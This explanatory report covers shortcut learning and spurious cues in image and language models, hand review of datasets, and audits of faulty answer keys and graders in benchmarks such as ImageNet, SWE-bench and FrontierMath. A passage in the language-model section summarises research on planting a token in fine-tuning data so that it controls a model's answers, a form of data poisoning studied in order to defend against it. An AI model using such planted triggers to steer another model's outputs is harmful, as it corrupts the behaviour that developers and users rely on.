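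Some methods try to avoid labels by training a model briefly and treating whatever it learns first as the cue. They failed here because the model learned the two cues at different times. After one pass through the data, its answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were around 71%. Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture and estimates which layers suit a new picture. It doesn't need labels for individual pictures, but its users must already know what kinds of cue to alter.

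Newer methods have done better. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) repeats the UrbanCars experiment and compares methods by their accuracy on the group of pictures they handle worst. Standard training scored 98.5% on the training mix but 20.0% on its worst group. Several methods that needed no labels scored between 22% and 33% on their worst groups. A version of the paper's new method that starts from a hand-made list scored 94.1% on its worst group and 97.3% on the training mix.

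### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a cue that nobody had planted. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, probably because they came from carton factories' websites. The validation set, which people commonly use to score ImageNet models, has no carton pictures with the watermark. A ResNet-50 classifier got only 48% of its carton pictures right, compared with 76% over all categories.

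The researchers measured reliance on the watermark by adding a similar one to every validation picture, creating a test set called ImageNet-W. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Part of that drop may have come from the watermark covering the object, since the average probability the model gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. But obstruction cannot explain why the model's accuracy on actual cartons rose by 40 points.

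Larger models and more pretraining (training on a broad collection of data before the task itself) reduced the effect but did not remove it. One classifier lost 14.1 points on ImageNet-W when trained on ImageNet alone, and 6.5 points when first pretrained on about a billion other images. The most accurate model in the comparison, a much larger one pretrained on 3.6 billion images, lost 3.1 points and still gained 18 points on cartons. A large model of a newer design lost only 6.2 points with no extra data, so some of the improvement came from the type of network. More data can also add more examples of the same cue. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of up to two billion images that developers use for pretraining.

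Pretraining sometimes helped with one cue and hurt with another. In one model, it more than halved the loss of accuracy on drawings and other renditions of familiar objects, but nearly doubled reliance on the background when the researchers retrained only the final layer. When they retrained the whole model, it relied on the background slightly less than it did without pretraining. On ImageNet, suppressing one cue often increased reliance on others by only a few percent, generally less than on UrbanCars.

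### Correction with little data

Tests of correction methods often provide hundreds of examples in which the cue misleads. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five methods with far fewer such examples. They used five image tasks, four of them in two versions, for a total of nine cases. The four tasks they altered each had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the cue matched the answer 98% of the time in at least one class. A group in which the cue misled had only eight training images and two validation images.

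The table gives one version of each task. The group average is the mean of a model's accuracies on the four combinations of answer and cue, so rare combinations count as much as common ones.

| Task | Cue | Validation accuracy before correction | Group average on the test set | Group average after the best correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 94.5% |
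| Smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue images | Colour cast from the hospital | 99.0% | 55.3% | 81.3% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 89.3% | 72.5% | 83.9% |

The model with the highest validation accuracy, 99.0%, scored close to chance on the balanced test set. The blond-hair model did less badly, perhaps because gender is complicated to recognise in a face and so is a less available cue. The cue in the follicle data occurred naturally and was weaker than the planted ones.

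Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) gave the best group average in six of the nine cases. It alters an image just enough to change the model's answer, and a teacher then checks whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. In these experiments, the teacher was a second model, trained on balanced data, that stood in for a human expert. CFKD thus had help that the other methods lacked, although they received the true group labels in the main comparison. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so an independent replication would be useful.

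No method worked in every case. In the other version of the cancer task, CFKD left the group average at 75.4% and lowered accuracy on the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only a model's final layer on balanced data, did best on that version but achieved little in most other cases. In the altered tasks it had only 32 images, and the models usually classified all of them correctly already, so there was almost nothing to correct.

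Choosing among corrected models was also difficult. With two validation images in a group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so luck strongly affects which model looks best. When Delzer and Bender replaced the true group labels with automatically generated ones, results usually got worse. A few improved, which they attribute largely to this unreliable selection.

### Language models

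Language models can still learn a planted cue during fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), even though they have usually already been trained on a great deal of text. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) inserted a token, a short unit of text, into fine-tuning examples so that it appeared with one of the answers. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. The paper's project page describes a model that originally put 14,003 of 25,000 items in one class and 10,997 in the other. After training in which a single date appeared with the first class, the model put 24,686 items in that class. When the date appeared with the second class instead, it put 24,488 items in the second.

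*Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* reports the same weakness across three families of language model and four datasets. In a thesis on these experiments, Mateos Salles found that giving LoRA more parameters to train increased reliance on the cue when the planting was light and reduced it when the planting was heavy.

The position of the right answer can also be a cue. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), researchers altered training questions from the MMLU benchmark so that option C was correct 75% of the time. They then trained a model on these questions with COCONUT, a method in which the model reasons in internal vectors instead of words. The model became biased toward C, but its accuracy on the validation questions fell only slightly. About 70% of its wrong answers were now C, compared with roughly 30% before.

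Weaker or less convenient cues have less consistent effects. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared cues present at rates of 10% and 90% in mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents. Models often did worse at the higher rate, but not always, and none of three common fine-tuning methods was always best. In the arithmetic experiments of *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), certain values of one number, such as 0 or 2, were directly correlated with the answer. Models skipped calculation steps more often when one of those values appeared.

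Shortcuts learned in fine-tuning may be partly separable from what a model has learned about the task. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) split the change that fine-tuning had made to a model's parameters into components and discarded the weakest. On a dataset of online comments, this shrank the accuracy gap caused by a cue up to fivefold and lowered accuracy by less than two points. They tested three models on four datasets and call the evidence preliminary.

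### From planted cues to real benchmarks

Experimenters choose how reliable a planted cue is and how easy it is to use, and most choose cues that are easy to use and right at least 95% of the time. Their results show what a model will probably do with such a cue, but not how often real benchmarks contain one. The ImageNet watermark occurred naturally, but it was tied to only one of the thousand categories, cartons, and the validation pictures of cartons didn't contain it, so using it could not raise the model's score on them.

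Data with a planted cue can also contain other cues that the researchers don't know about. When Delzer and Bender used an automatic method to group images by how the model had classified them, it sometimes found patterns they had not intended. Some tissue images had a black bar across them, and all of those in the training sample happened to belong to one class. In the blond-hair task, the method grouped the portraits by background colour instead of gender. The researchers had no labels for either feature, so they could not measure how much it affected the models' accuracy.

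## Reading examples by hand: what a sample can reveal

A person looking through the tissue images would have seen the black bar without any automatic method. Reading a few hundred examples is enough to settle some questions about a dataset, however large it is.

### Estimating how many items are faulty

Suppose 1% of the items in a dataset are faulty, because the question is garbled or the answer key is wrong. The chance that 300 randomly chosen items are all sound is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so someone who reads 300 has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty item.

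If a reader checks n sampled items and finds no faulty ones, the rule of three says with 95% confidence that at most about 3/n of the dataset is faulty. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the faulty share p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean items, up to about 1% of the dataset may still be faulty, or 10,000 in a million items. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean items.

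The rule assumes that the reader picks items at random and recognises every fault. A reader who misses half of the faults and finds none in 300 items can conclude only that the faulty share is probably below 2%.

When a sample does contain faults, it gives an estimate of how common they are. In *DermArtifactDB*, Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) used two automated methods to label 19,000 skin photographs for seven things that are not part of the skin, such as rulers and ink. They accepted most of the labels on which the methods agreed, but checked 3,990 of them, from 570 randomly chosen photographs, and corrected 110 (2.8%). At that rate, about 3,400 of the roughly 124,000 agreed labels would be wrong.

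### Faulty items and cues

A person can recognise a faulty item without seeing any others, but a cue is a pattern across items, all of which may be correct.

If a dataset has 20 equally common classes and a fifth of the pictures in one class carry a small mark found nowhere else, marked pictures make up 1% of the data, the same share as the faulty items above. A random sample of 300 pictures would contain about three of them. One such sample in five would contain one or none, too few to show a pattern. In the rest, the reader would come across the marked pictures several minutes apart, among nearly 300 others, and each marked picture would have the right label.

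Three marked pictures in the same class would be good evidence that the mark is related to the class, if the reader already knew which mark to count. If the mark were unrelated to the class, all three would fall in the same class in only one sample in 400. But a reader who doesn't know what to look for might equally have noticed hats, fences or handwriting. If 400 features unrelated to the class each appear in three pictures, about one of them will appear in only one class by chance.

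Reading class by class makes the pattern easier to see. Fifteen pictures from each of the 20 classes also come to 300, and about three of them are marked, but those three are all in the same group of fifteen. With 50 pictures from each class, the reader would see about ten marked ones together.

Reading examples one class at a time helps most with rare classes. A random sample of 300 ImageNet training images has only about a one in four chance of including any from the carton class, but someone who looked through the carton images together would soon notice a Chinese watermark repeated across them. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, though, so reading 50 images from each would mean reading 50,000, which would take about 139 hours at ten seconds per image.

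For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) examined images from ChestXray14, a dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays whose builders had labelled them by searching the written reports for keywords. Oakden-Rayner looked through about 100 images from each category and then checked 50 others from each. In the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) category, 80% of the positive cases had the same cue, a chest drain, which is the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Often nothing else in the image showed a collapsed lung, probably because the treatment had worked.

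The pneumothorax labels were technically right, since patients with a drain do have the condition. But a model that recognised only drains would find 80% of the cases and miss the untreated patients, whom doctors most need to identify.

Grouping by class helps less when the cue is common in every class. *Global Saliency* (2019) reports how often the ink marks that doctors draw to show where to take a biopsy appear in a set of 12,563 skin photographs. They appear with 58% of melanomas, 48% of moles and 74% of basal cell carcinomas, another skin cancer. A sample of 50 melanomas and 50 moles would therefore have ink on about 29 melanomas and 24 moles on average, a gap that chance could easily produce. Someone would have to check nearly 400 photographs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

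### Reading mistakes and reading right answers

People who examine a model's answers by hand usually read its mistakes, a practice called error analysis. This saves time, since a model with 97% accuracy leaves only 3% of the test to read. But a shortcut mostly produces right answers, which error analysis skips.

Mistakes can expose a shortcut if the test set includes items on which the cue misleads. All of Model B's mistakes in the earlier example were on such items, so a reader who went through them might well work out what B was doing. If the cue never misleads, no mistakes will reveal the shortcut. For example, the networks that sorted cars from trucks by a handwritten digit scored 100%, so there were no mistakes to read.

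None of the carton pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong had the Chinese-text watermark. A person looking only at those mistakes would have seen ordinary cartons and no sign that the model relied on the watermark, because the evidence was in the training pictures.

Reading only one kind of item can mislead a dataset's builders too. MURA, a collection of 40,561 X-ray images of arms and hands, labels each study normal or abnormal. Its builders reviewed 100 abnormal studies and found degenerative joint disease in 35, which gave the impression that the labels covered that disease. Oakden-Rayner relabelled 714 cases without seeing the original labels and found that only 60% of those with degenerative disease had been labelled abnormal. The rest had been labelled normal, and the builders had not reviewed the normal studies.

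### Two hand reviews of ImageNet

The most thorough readings of ImageNet predictions date from 2020 and 2022 and cover models that newer ones have replaced. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) started with 72 image classifiers published between 2012 and 2018. Over three months, three of the researchers judged every distinct answer the classifiers had given for each of 40,683 test pictures, 182,597 in all. About half of the pictures came from ImageNet itself and the rest from a later replication.

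The three researchers and two colleagues then trained themselves to do the task. They practised on 3,000 other pictures, consulted a dog-show judge about difficult breeds and wrote a 400-page guide to the categories. Each of the five then labelled 2,000 pictures, which took about 36 hours per person. The median time was 26 seconds a picture and the average was 65 seconds, but a few pictures took as long as 40 minutes. At that average, one person would need about 11 years of forty-hour weeks to label ImageNet's training set.

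After training, the readers reviewed the 2,000 pictures again and changed earlier labels on 239 of them, because they now knew the categories much better.

In one study, 18.2% of the ImageNet pictures had more than one correct label. Giving credit for any correct label raised the models' scores by a median of 8.9 points but hardly changed their order. The usual scores had therefore been too low, but they were still a good guide to which model was better.

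On the 1,000 ImageNet pictures in the human test, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best model scored 95.5%. The people and the models had trouble with different pictures. All five people mislabeled the same ten of the test's 2,000 pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models mislabeled the same 27 pictures, and 19 of those showed objects, such as a cup and a nail.

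By 2022, the best models made so few mistakes that a small team could review them all. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) tested a model with three billion parameters on the roughly 20,000 ImageNet pictures that Shankar and colleagues had relabelled. The model appeared to have made 676 mistakes. Five reviewers examined them, discussed the disputed ones and settled any remaining disagreements by majority vote.

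The reviewers decided that in 298 of the cases marked as mistakes, or 44%, the model had been right, the picture was unclear or the answer key was at fault. This raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. They accepted "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign, for example, after recognising a bridge in the background, working out which city it was in and searching for pictures of the taxis there.

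The reviewers sorted the remaining 378 mistakes into four kinds.

| Kind of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar categories | 64.0% | A wall clock called a sundial |
| Naming the nearest category for something ImageNet has no category for | 14.3% | A chinchilla called a hamster |
| Giving an answer that the surroundings may have suggested, or that has no clear basis | 13.8% | A desk with a screen and mouse, but no computer, called a desktop computer |
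| Misjudging an unusual example of a category | 7.9% | A stove called a hamper |

The reviewers considered about 40% of the mistakes major, meaning obviously wrong to a person who understands the categories. On the 1,000 pictures from the earlier human test, a second model scored 98.6%, against 97.4% for the best of the five people under the revised labels. That person did slightly better than the model on objects, with 99.0% to its 98.8%.

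The third row of the table comes closest to a count of shortcuts, at about 52 pictures out of 20,000. It doesn't measure how often the model relied on an object's surroundings, because nobody reviewed the model's correct answers. If a cluttered desk suggested "desktop computer" and there was a computer on the desk, the answer was correct and wasn't counted. The classification also depends on what five people thought a picture looked like, and they did not test what the model had used.

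Shankar and colleagues reviewed right answers as well as wrong ones, but they judged whether each label fitted its picture. A watermarked picture of a carton passes that check if it is labelled "carton", even if the model relied on the watermark. To find that cue, a reader would have to compare many right answers and look for what else the pictures had in common.

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) uses the labels from both reviews to classify models' errors automatically, so people no longer have to classify each one by hand.

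### Whether people notice cues

Even a reader looking at the right pictures may not notice the cue. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty did not report it, although eye-tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

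In a case reported in a review by Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, radiologists doing routine readings of brain scans missed known lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. Hults and colleagues warn that many such errors may have causes other than misplaced attention. The evidence is also indirect, because the radiologists were diagnosing patients rather than checking a dataset. Still, it suggests that a reader checking labels could look straight at a cue without remarking on it, as researchers did for years with the source tag on the horse pictures.

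People can easily find a possible cue once they know what to look for. A dermatologist and a computer-vision researcher reviewed skin photographs for Gómez-Martínez and colleagues and noted whether each contained part of a ruler. Their agreement on rulers, corrected for chance, was 0.98 out of 1, though both could see the automated methods' answers, which may have increased their agreement. Rulers appear in about a fifth of the 19,000 photographs, but the original collection has labels only for the diagnosis.

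Some cues may escape even a reader who is looking for them. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) starts from an earlier experiment in which researchers covered the lesions with black boxes that hid at least 70% of each picture. A network trained on what remained still ranked a malignant case above a benign one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Bissoto and colleagues also replaced the visible background with an average one, the figure fell to about 60%. The network had evidently used the background, although some of that use may have been legitimate, since the skin around a lesion can be relevant to the diagnosis.

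To find out what the network was using, Bissoto and colleagues went through 3,466 photographs by hand and recorded seven possible cues: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and adhesive patches. Each had only a modest correlation with malignancy. The network may have combined several weak cues, but Bissoto and colleagues think it more probable that the important cues are hard for people to see, such as slight differences between cameras or clinics. This is a conjecture, because they had not identified any such difference, but they could not rule it out by checking the photographs carefully and finding no strong cue.

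### Unclear questions, wrong categories and ideas for tests

Reading examples by hand works best when one example, or a few from the same class, is enough to reveal the problem. ImageNet has separate categories for "lakeshore" and "seashore", but a reader can see that a photograph of a shoreline doesn't show whether the water is a lake or the sea. Another picture shows a groom and a woman in a gown in the foreground with a fence behind them, and its official label is "picket fence". A model that answers "gown" is marked wrong, although it has correctly named something in the picture.

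MURA's problem also came from an unclear question. Its builders let each radiologist decide what counted as abnormal. Members of the team later told Oakden-Rayner that many radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age, which would explain why so much joint disease in the collection is labeled normal.

A category can also contain images of the wrong condition. Emphysema usually means a lung disease, but subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin. The program that labelled ChestXray14 had evidently not distinguished the two, and 86% of the images in its emphysema category showed subcutaneous emphysema. A radiologist could see the error in the images, but checking the labels against the reports would not have exposed it, because the reports did contain the word "emphysema".

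Reading can also suggest which cues to test. For some of their model's worst mistakes, Vasudevan and colleagues looked up the ten training pictures that the model represented most similarly. The model answered "dishwasher" for one picture that did not show a dishwasher, and eight of the ten similar training pictures showed cluttered dishes with the machine out of view. It also called a hammer a shovel. The hammer was standing upright outdoors, as were the shovels in all ten training pictures, and no other hammer in the validation set was outdoors or upright. These comparisons don't prove that the model relied on the dishes or the setting, but a researcher can use them to decide what to change in a test picture.

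Researchers have tested whether a classifier uses ink on skin as a cue. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), they photographed the same 130 lesions with and without ink and gave both sets to a melanoma classifier approved for medical use in Europe. It raised false alarms on 17 of the 107 harmless moles when they were unmarked and on 58 when they were marked with ink.

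## Audits of answer keys and graders

Large benchmarks have too many items for people to check them all. In most audits, a program scans the whole dataset and flags items that look faulty, and people then judge those items.

Reviewers can overrule the program when it flags a sound item, but usually nobody checks the faulty items it misses. The number of faults an audit confirms is therefore a minimum, unless the auditors also check some items the program did not flag.

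### Confident learning

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller published the best-known early audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, in 2021. They searched ten widely used test sets for label errors using confident learning, which compares each label with a classifier's probabilities.

The auditors first divide the data into parts. They train a classifier on all the parts but one, and record the probability it gives to each class for every item in the part they left out. They repeat this for each part, so that every item's probabilities come from a classifier that wasn't trained on that item's label and can't have memorised a mistake in it.

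The auditors then set a threshold for each class, because classifiers are more confident about some classes than others. The threshold for class j is the average probability that the classifier gives to j on the items labelled j:

t_j = (sum of p_j(x) over all items x labelled j) / (number of items labelled j)

For each item, the program picks the most probable class among those whose probabilities reach their thresholds. If that class differs from the item's label, the program flags the item.

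Suppose a classifier gives pictures labelled "dog" an average dog probability of 0.90, and pictures labelled "fox" an average fox probability of 0.70. The program flags a picture labelled "dog" if its fox probability is 0.75, because that is above the fox average, but it does not flag a picture labelled "fox" with a dog probability of 0.80, because that is below the dog average.

Finally, people check the flagged items. In ImageNet's validation set, the program flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 pictures. Five paid online workers looked at each flagged picture and confirmed 2,916 errors, a little over half. For the largest datasets, the workers checked a sample of the flagged items, and the researchers used it to estimate the total number of errors.

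| Test set | Contents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs in 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Posts from online discussion groups | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
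| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs in 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 10.12% |

"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets. On ImageNet with corrected labels, ResNet-50 still scored higher than ResNet-18, a smaller related classifier. But the order would have reversed if the share of pictures that originally had wrong labels had been about six percentage points higher. The paper's explanation is that larger models learn more of the labellers' systematic mistakes, which raises their scores when the test labels contain the same mistakes.

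### Programming tests that reject correct code

In a programming benchmark, the answer key is usually a set of tests, which are short programs that run the model's code and check the results. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from bugs that users reported in open-source Python projects and that programmers later fixed. The model gets the bug report and the project's code from before the fix. Its code must pass all the tests, which it cannot see.

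Some of the tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress on this set had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes how the company investigated the slowdown.

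OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the code; in 18.8%, they checked for features the problem description did not mention; and 5.1% had other faults.

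One problem asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the original programmer had written but the description never mentioned. A model that solved the problem with a function of any other name would fail. Another problem was based on a fix for three faults in a mathematical function. The description covered only one fault and the tests covered all three, so models often made the requested repair correctly but still failed.

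The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose because a model had struggled with them. That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, so little room remained above the best score of 80.9%. Three engineers had approved each of these problems in 2024, so reading every item doesn't remove every fault.

Auditors who start from failures will also miss tests that accept bad solutions, because those solutions have passed. They will notice only tests that reject good ones. Error analysis of image classifiers has the same gap.

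### Answers that models had already seen

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. While working on the problem, the model wrote that the project had added this setting around version 4.1. Its training data had evidently included information about the later code.

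To look for contamination more widely, the company had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach each time. Another model judged how much the answers revealed, and a further check excluded cases in which GPT-5 had disclosed too much. All three models could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact fix for one problem after seeing a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave a fix with the correct line numbers from only the problem's ID.

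These examples prove that the models had been trained on some of the material, but they don't show how much this raised their scores. Researchers can measure that better with new questions. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had been trained on, partly because their training had included details that the description left out. An unfair test can favour a contaminated model over one that programs better, since only a model trained on the original fix is likely to choose the function name the tests expect.

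### SWE-Bench Pro

In the same publication, OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A program examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks.

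OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents ran the tests and inspected each project's files, partly to see whether a programmer could work out a missing detail from the surrounding code. A researcher read the agents' findings and judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the program's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

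The engineers upheld 87% of the program's flags, and the agent-based review upheld 70%. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little, which were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent-based review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the program had not flagged, so there may be more faulty tasks.

The faults affect scores in different directions, as do wrong keys and contamination.

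| Fault | How it affects marking | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | A right answer loses the mark | Too low, except for models that repeat the mistake |
| Overly strict tests | Working code fails because of an unstated detail | Too low |
| Instructions that omit a requirement | The model does what it was asked and fails | Too low |
| Misleading instructions | The model follows them to the wrong behaviour | Too low |
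| Tests that check too little | An incomplete solution passes | Too high |
| Answers in the training data | The model recalls a solution | Too high |

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro suggests that both kinds of fault affected the results. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so at least 56 passes must have been on broken tasks. In about 30 tasks, the main fault was that the tests checked too little. These tasks could account for some of the 56 passes, but at least 26 must have come from tasks with a different main fault. By the engineers' figures, at least 105 passes were on broken tasks, including at least 36 on tasks with a different main fault.

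The model may have guessed what the hidden tests required, or it may have seen the later code. In February, OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though much less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. Models can therefore pass some broken tasks, so developers cannot correct a score simply by subtracting the broken tasks from the total.

### Errors in a mathematics benchmark

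FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how much faulty items can lower scores. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Its Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports a final figure of 42% of the original 350 problems with errors. On 12 June, Epoch released a version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed.

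Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. On the corrected problems, the same model scored 82.5% and 58.5%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko.

A simple calculation shows whether the corrections are enough to explain the rise. If the model earned no marks on the faulty problems, its success rate on the sound ones was its old score divided by the share of problems that were sound.

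| | Faulty problems | Share that were sound | Old score | Implied score on sound problems | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 128 of 300 | 57% | 50% | 87% | 82.5% |
| Tier 4 | 19 of 50 | 62% | 38% | 61% | 58.5% |

The implied scores are close to the new ones, so the corrections could explain the whole rise. The match is only approximate, because the scores leave out a few public problems and the model may have earned some marks on faulty ones. But the old score, which had the model failing half of the problems in Tiers 1–3, greatly overstated how many it could not do.

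The models' rankings changed much less than their scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose but rankings stayed similar. Shankar and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave ImageNet models credit for any correct label.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, which could also have inflated its models' scores. It has all 290 private problems in the original Tiers 1–3, but the solutions to only 237. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the other 53. In the original Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, and the model solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the other 20. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, so these results give no clear sign that the access helped the model.

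### Faulty graders

A grader can mark an answer incorrectly even when the key is right. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a case from January 2026 in which Epoch found a fault in the grader for one problem, regraded the existing answers, and gave credit to four versions of GPT-5.2 and to GPT-5 Pro. In another case, the problem statement was wrong, and several models had correctly answered the question as written.

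Even multiple-choice questions can be hard to grade, because the grader has to find the chosen letter in the model's reply. If the reply contains no clear letter or more than one, the grader needs a fallback rule. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) applied different rules to the same replies to questions about images. On one benchmark, MMAD, the choice of rule changed a score by 22 points. It made no difference for three models that always gave a clear letter. The effect was usually much smaller on other benchmarks, but the paper notes that three points can separate the first and fifth models in a close contest.

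Many developers use a language model to grade free-text answers. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested such a grader on medical questions. It accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. A licensed veterinarian then reviewed 50 of its other decisions, agreed with 49 and called the other borderline. The veterinarian also thought two of the 50 answer keys looked wrong, so in this small sample the grader was at least as reliable as the key.

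### Agreement among models as a warning sign

When several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong. MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level questions, is good for testing this signal because experts had already checked part of it. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), fourteen experts re-examined 3,000 of the questions and published the result as MMLU-Redux. Some errors were copying mistakes, such as listing C as the answer when the original source had B, and others came from unclear questions. In virology, the worst subject, 57% of the questions they examined had an error. Across all of MMLU, an estimated 6.49% of questions have one.

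In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared the answers of twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that on 69 questions all twelve models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. One of the remaining two had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts preferred an option the models had not chosen.

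One disputed question asks what happens to a country's net exports and GDP when someone there buys an imported entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models were right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

When all twelve models disagreed with the key, the key was nearly always wrong. But all twelve disagreed with only 34 of the 85 wrong keys in the comparison that MMLU-Redux had already corrected. An auditor who relied on unanimous disagreement would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

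Unanimity misses many wrong keys because it fails if even one model gives a different answer. If each of twelve models had a 95% chance of answering correctly, and their errors were independent, all twelve would be right only 0.95¹², or 54%, of the time. Unanimity also fails if one model has seen the benchmark and learned its wrong answer. The models may also disagree when a question has no correct option, or several.

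Of the 63 wrong keys that unanimity caught, 34 were already known and 29 were on questions that MMLU-Redux had not covered. If unanimity catches 40% of the wrong keys on uncovered questions, as it did among the known errors, those questions contain about 72 wrong keys, and more than 40 are still undiscovered. The estimate is rough because the two groups of questions may differ.

### When models share a mistake

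When all twelve models gave the same answer to an MMLU question and the key gave another, that was strong evidence of an error in the key, because capable models from three companies rarely choose the same wrong answer to questions of that difficulty. Models are more likely to share a mistake on harder questions. They learn from much of the same web text, so another model's agreement adds less evidence than an independent opinion would.

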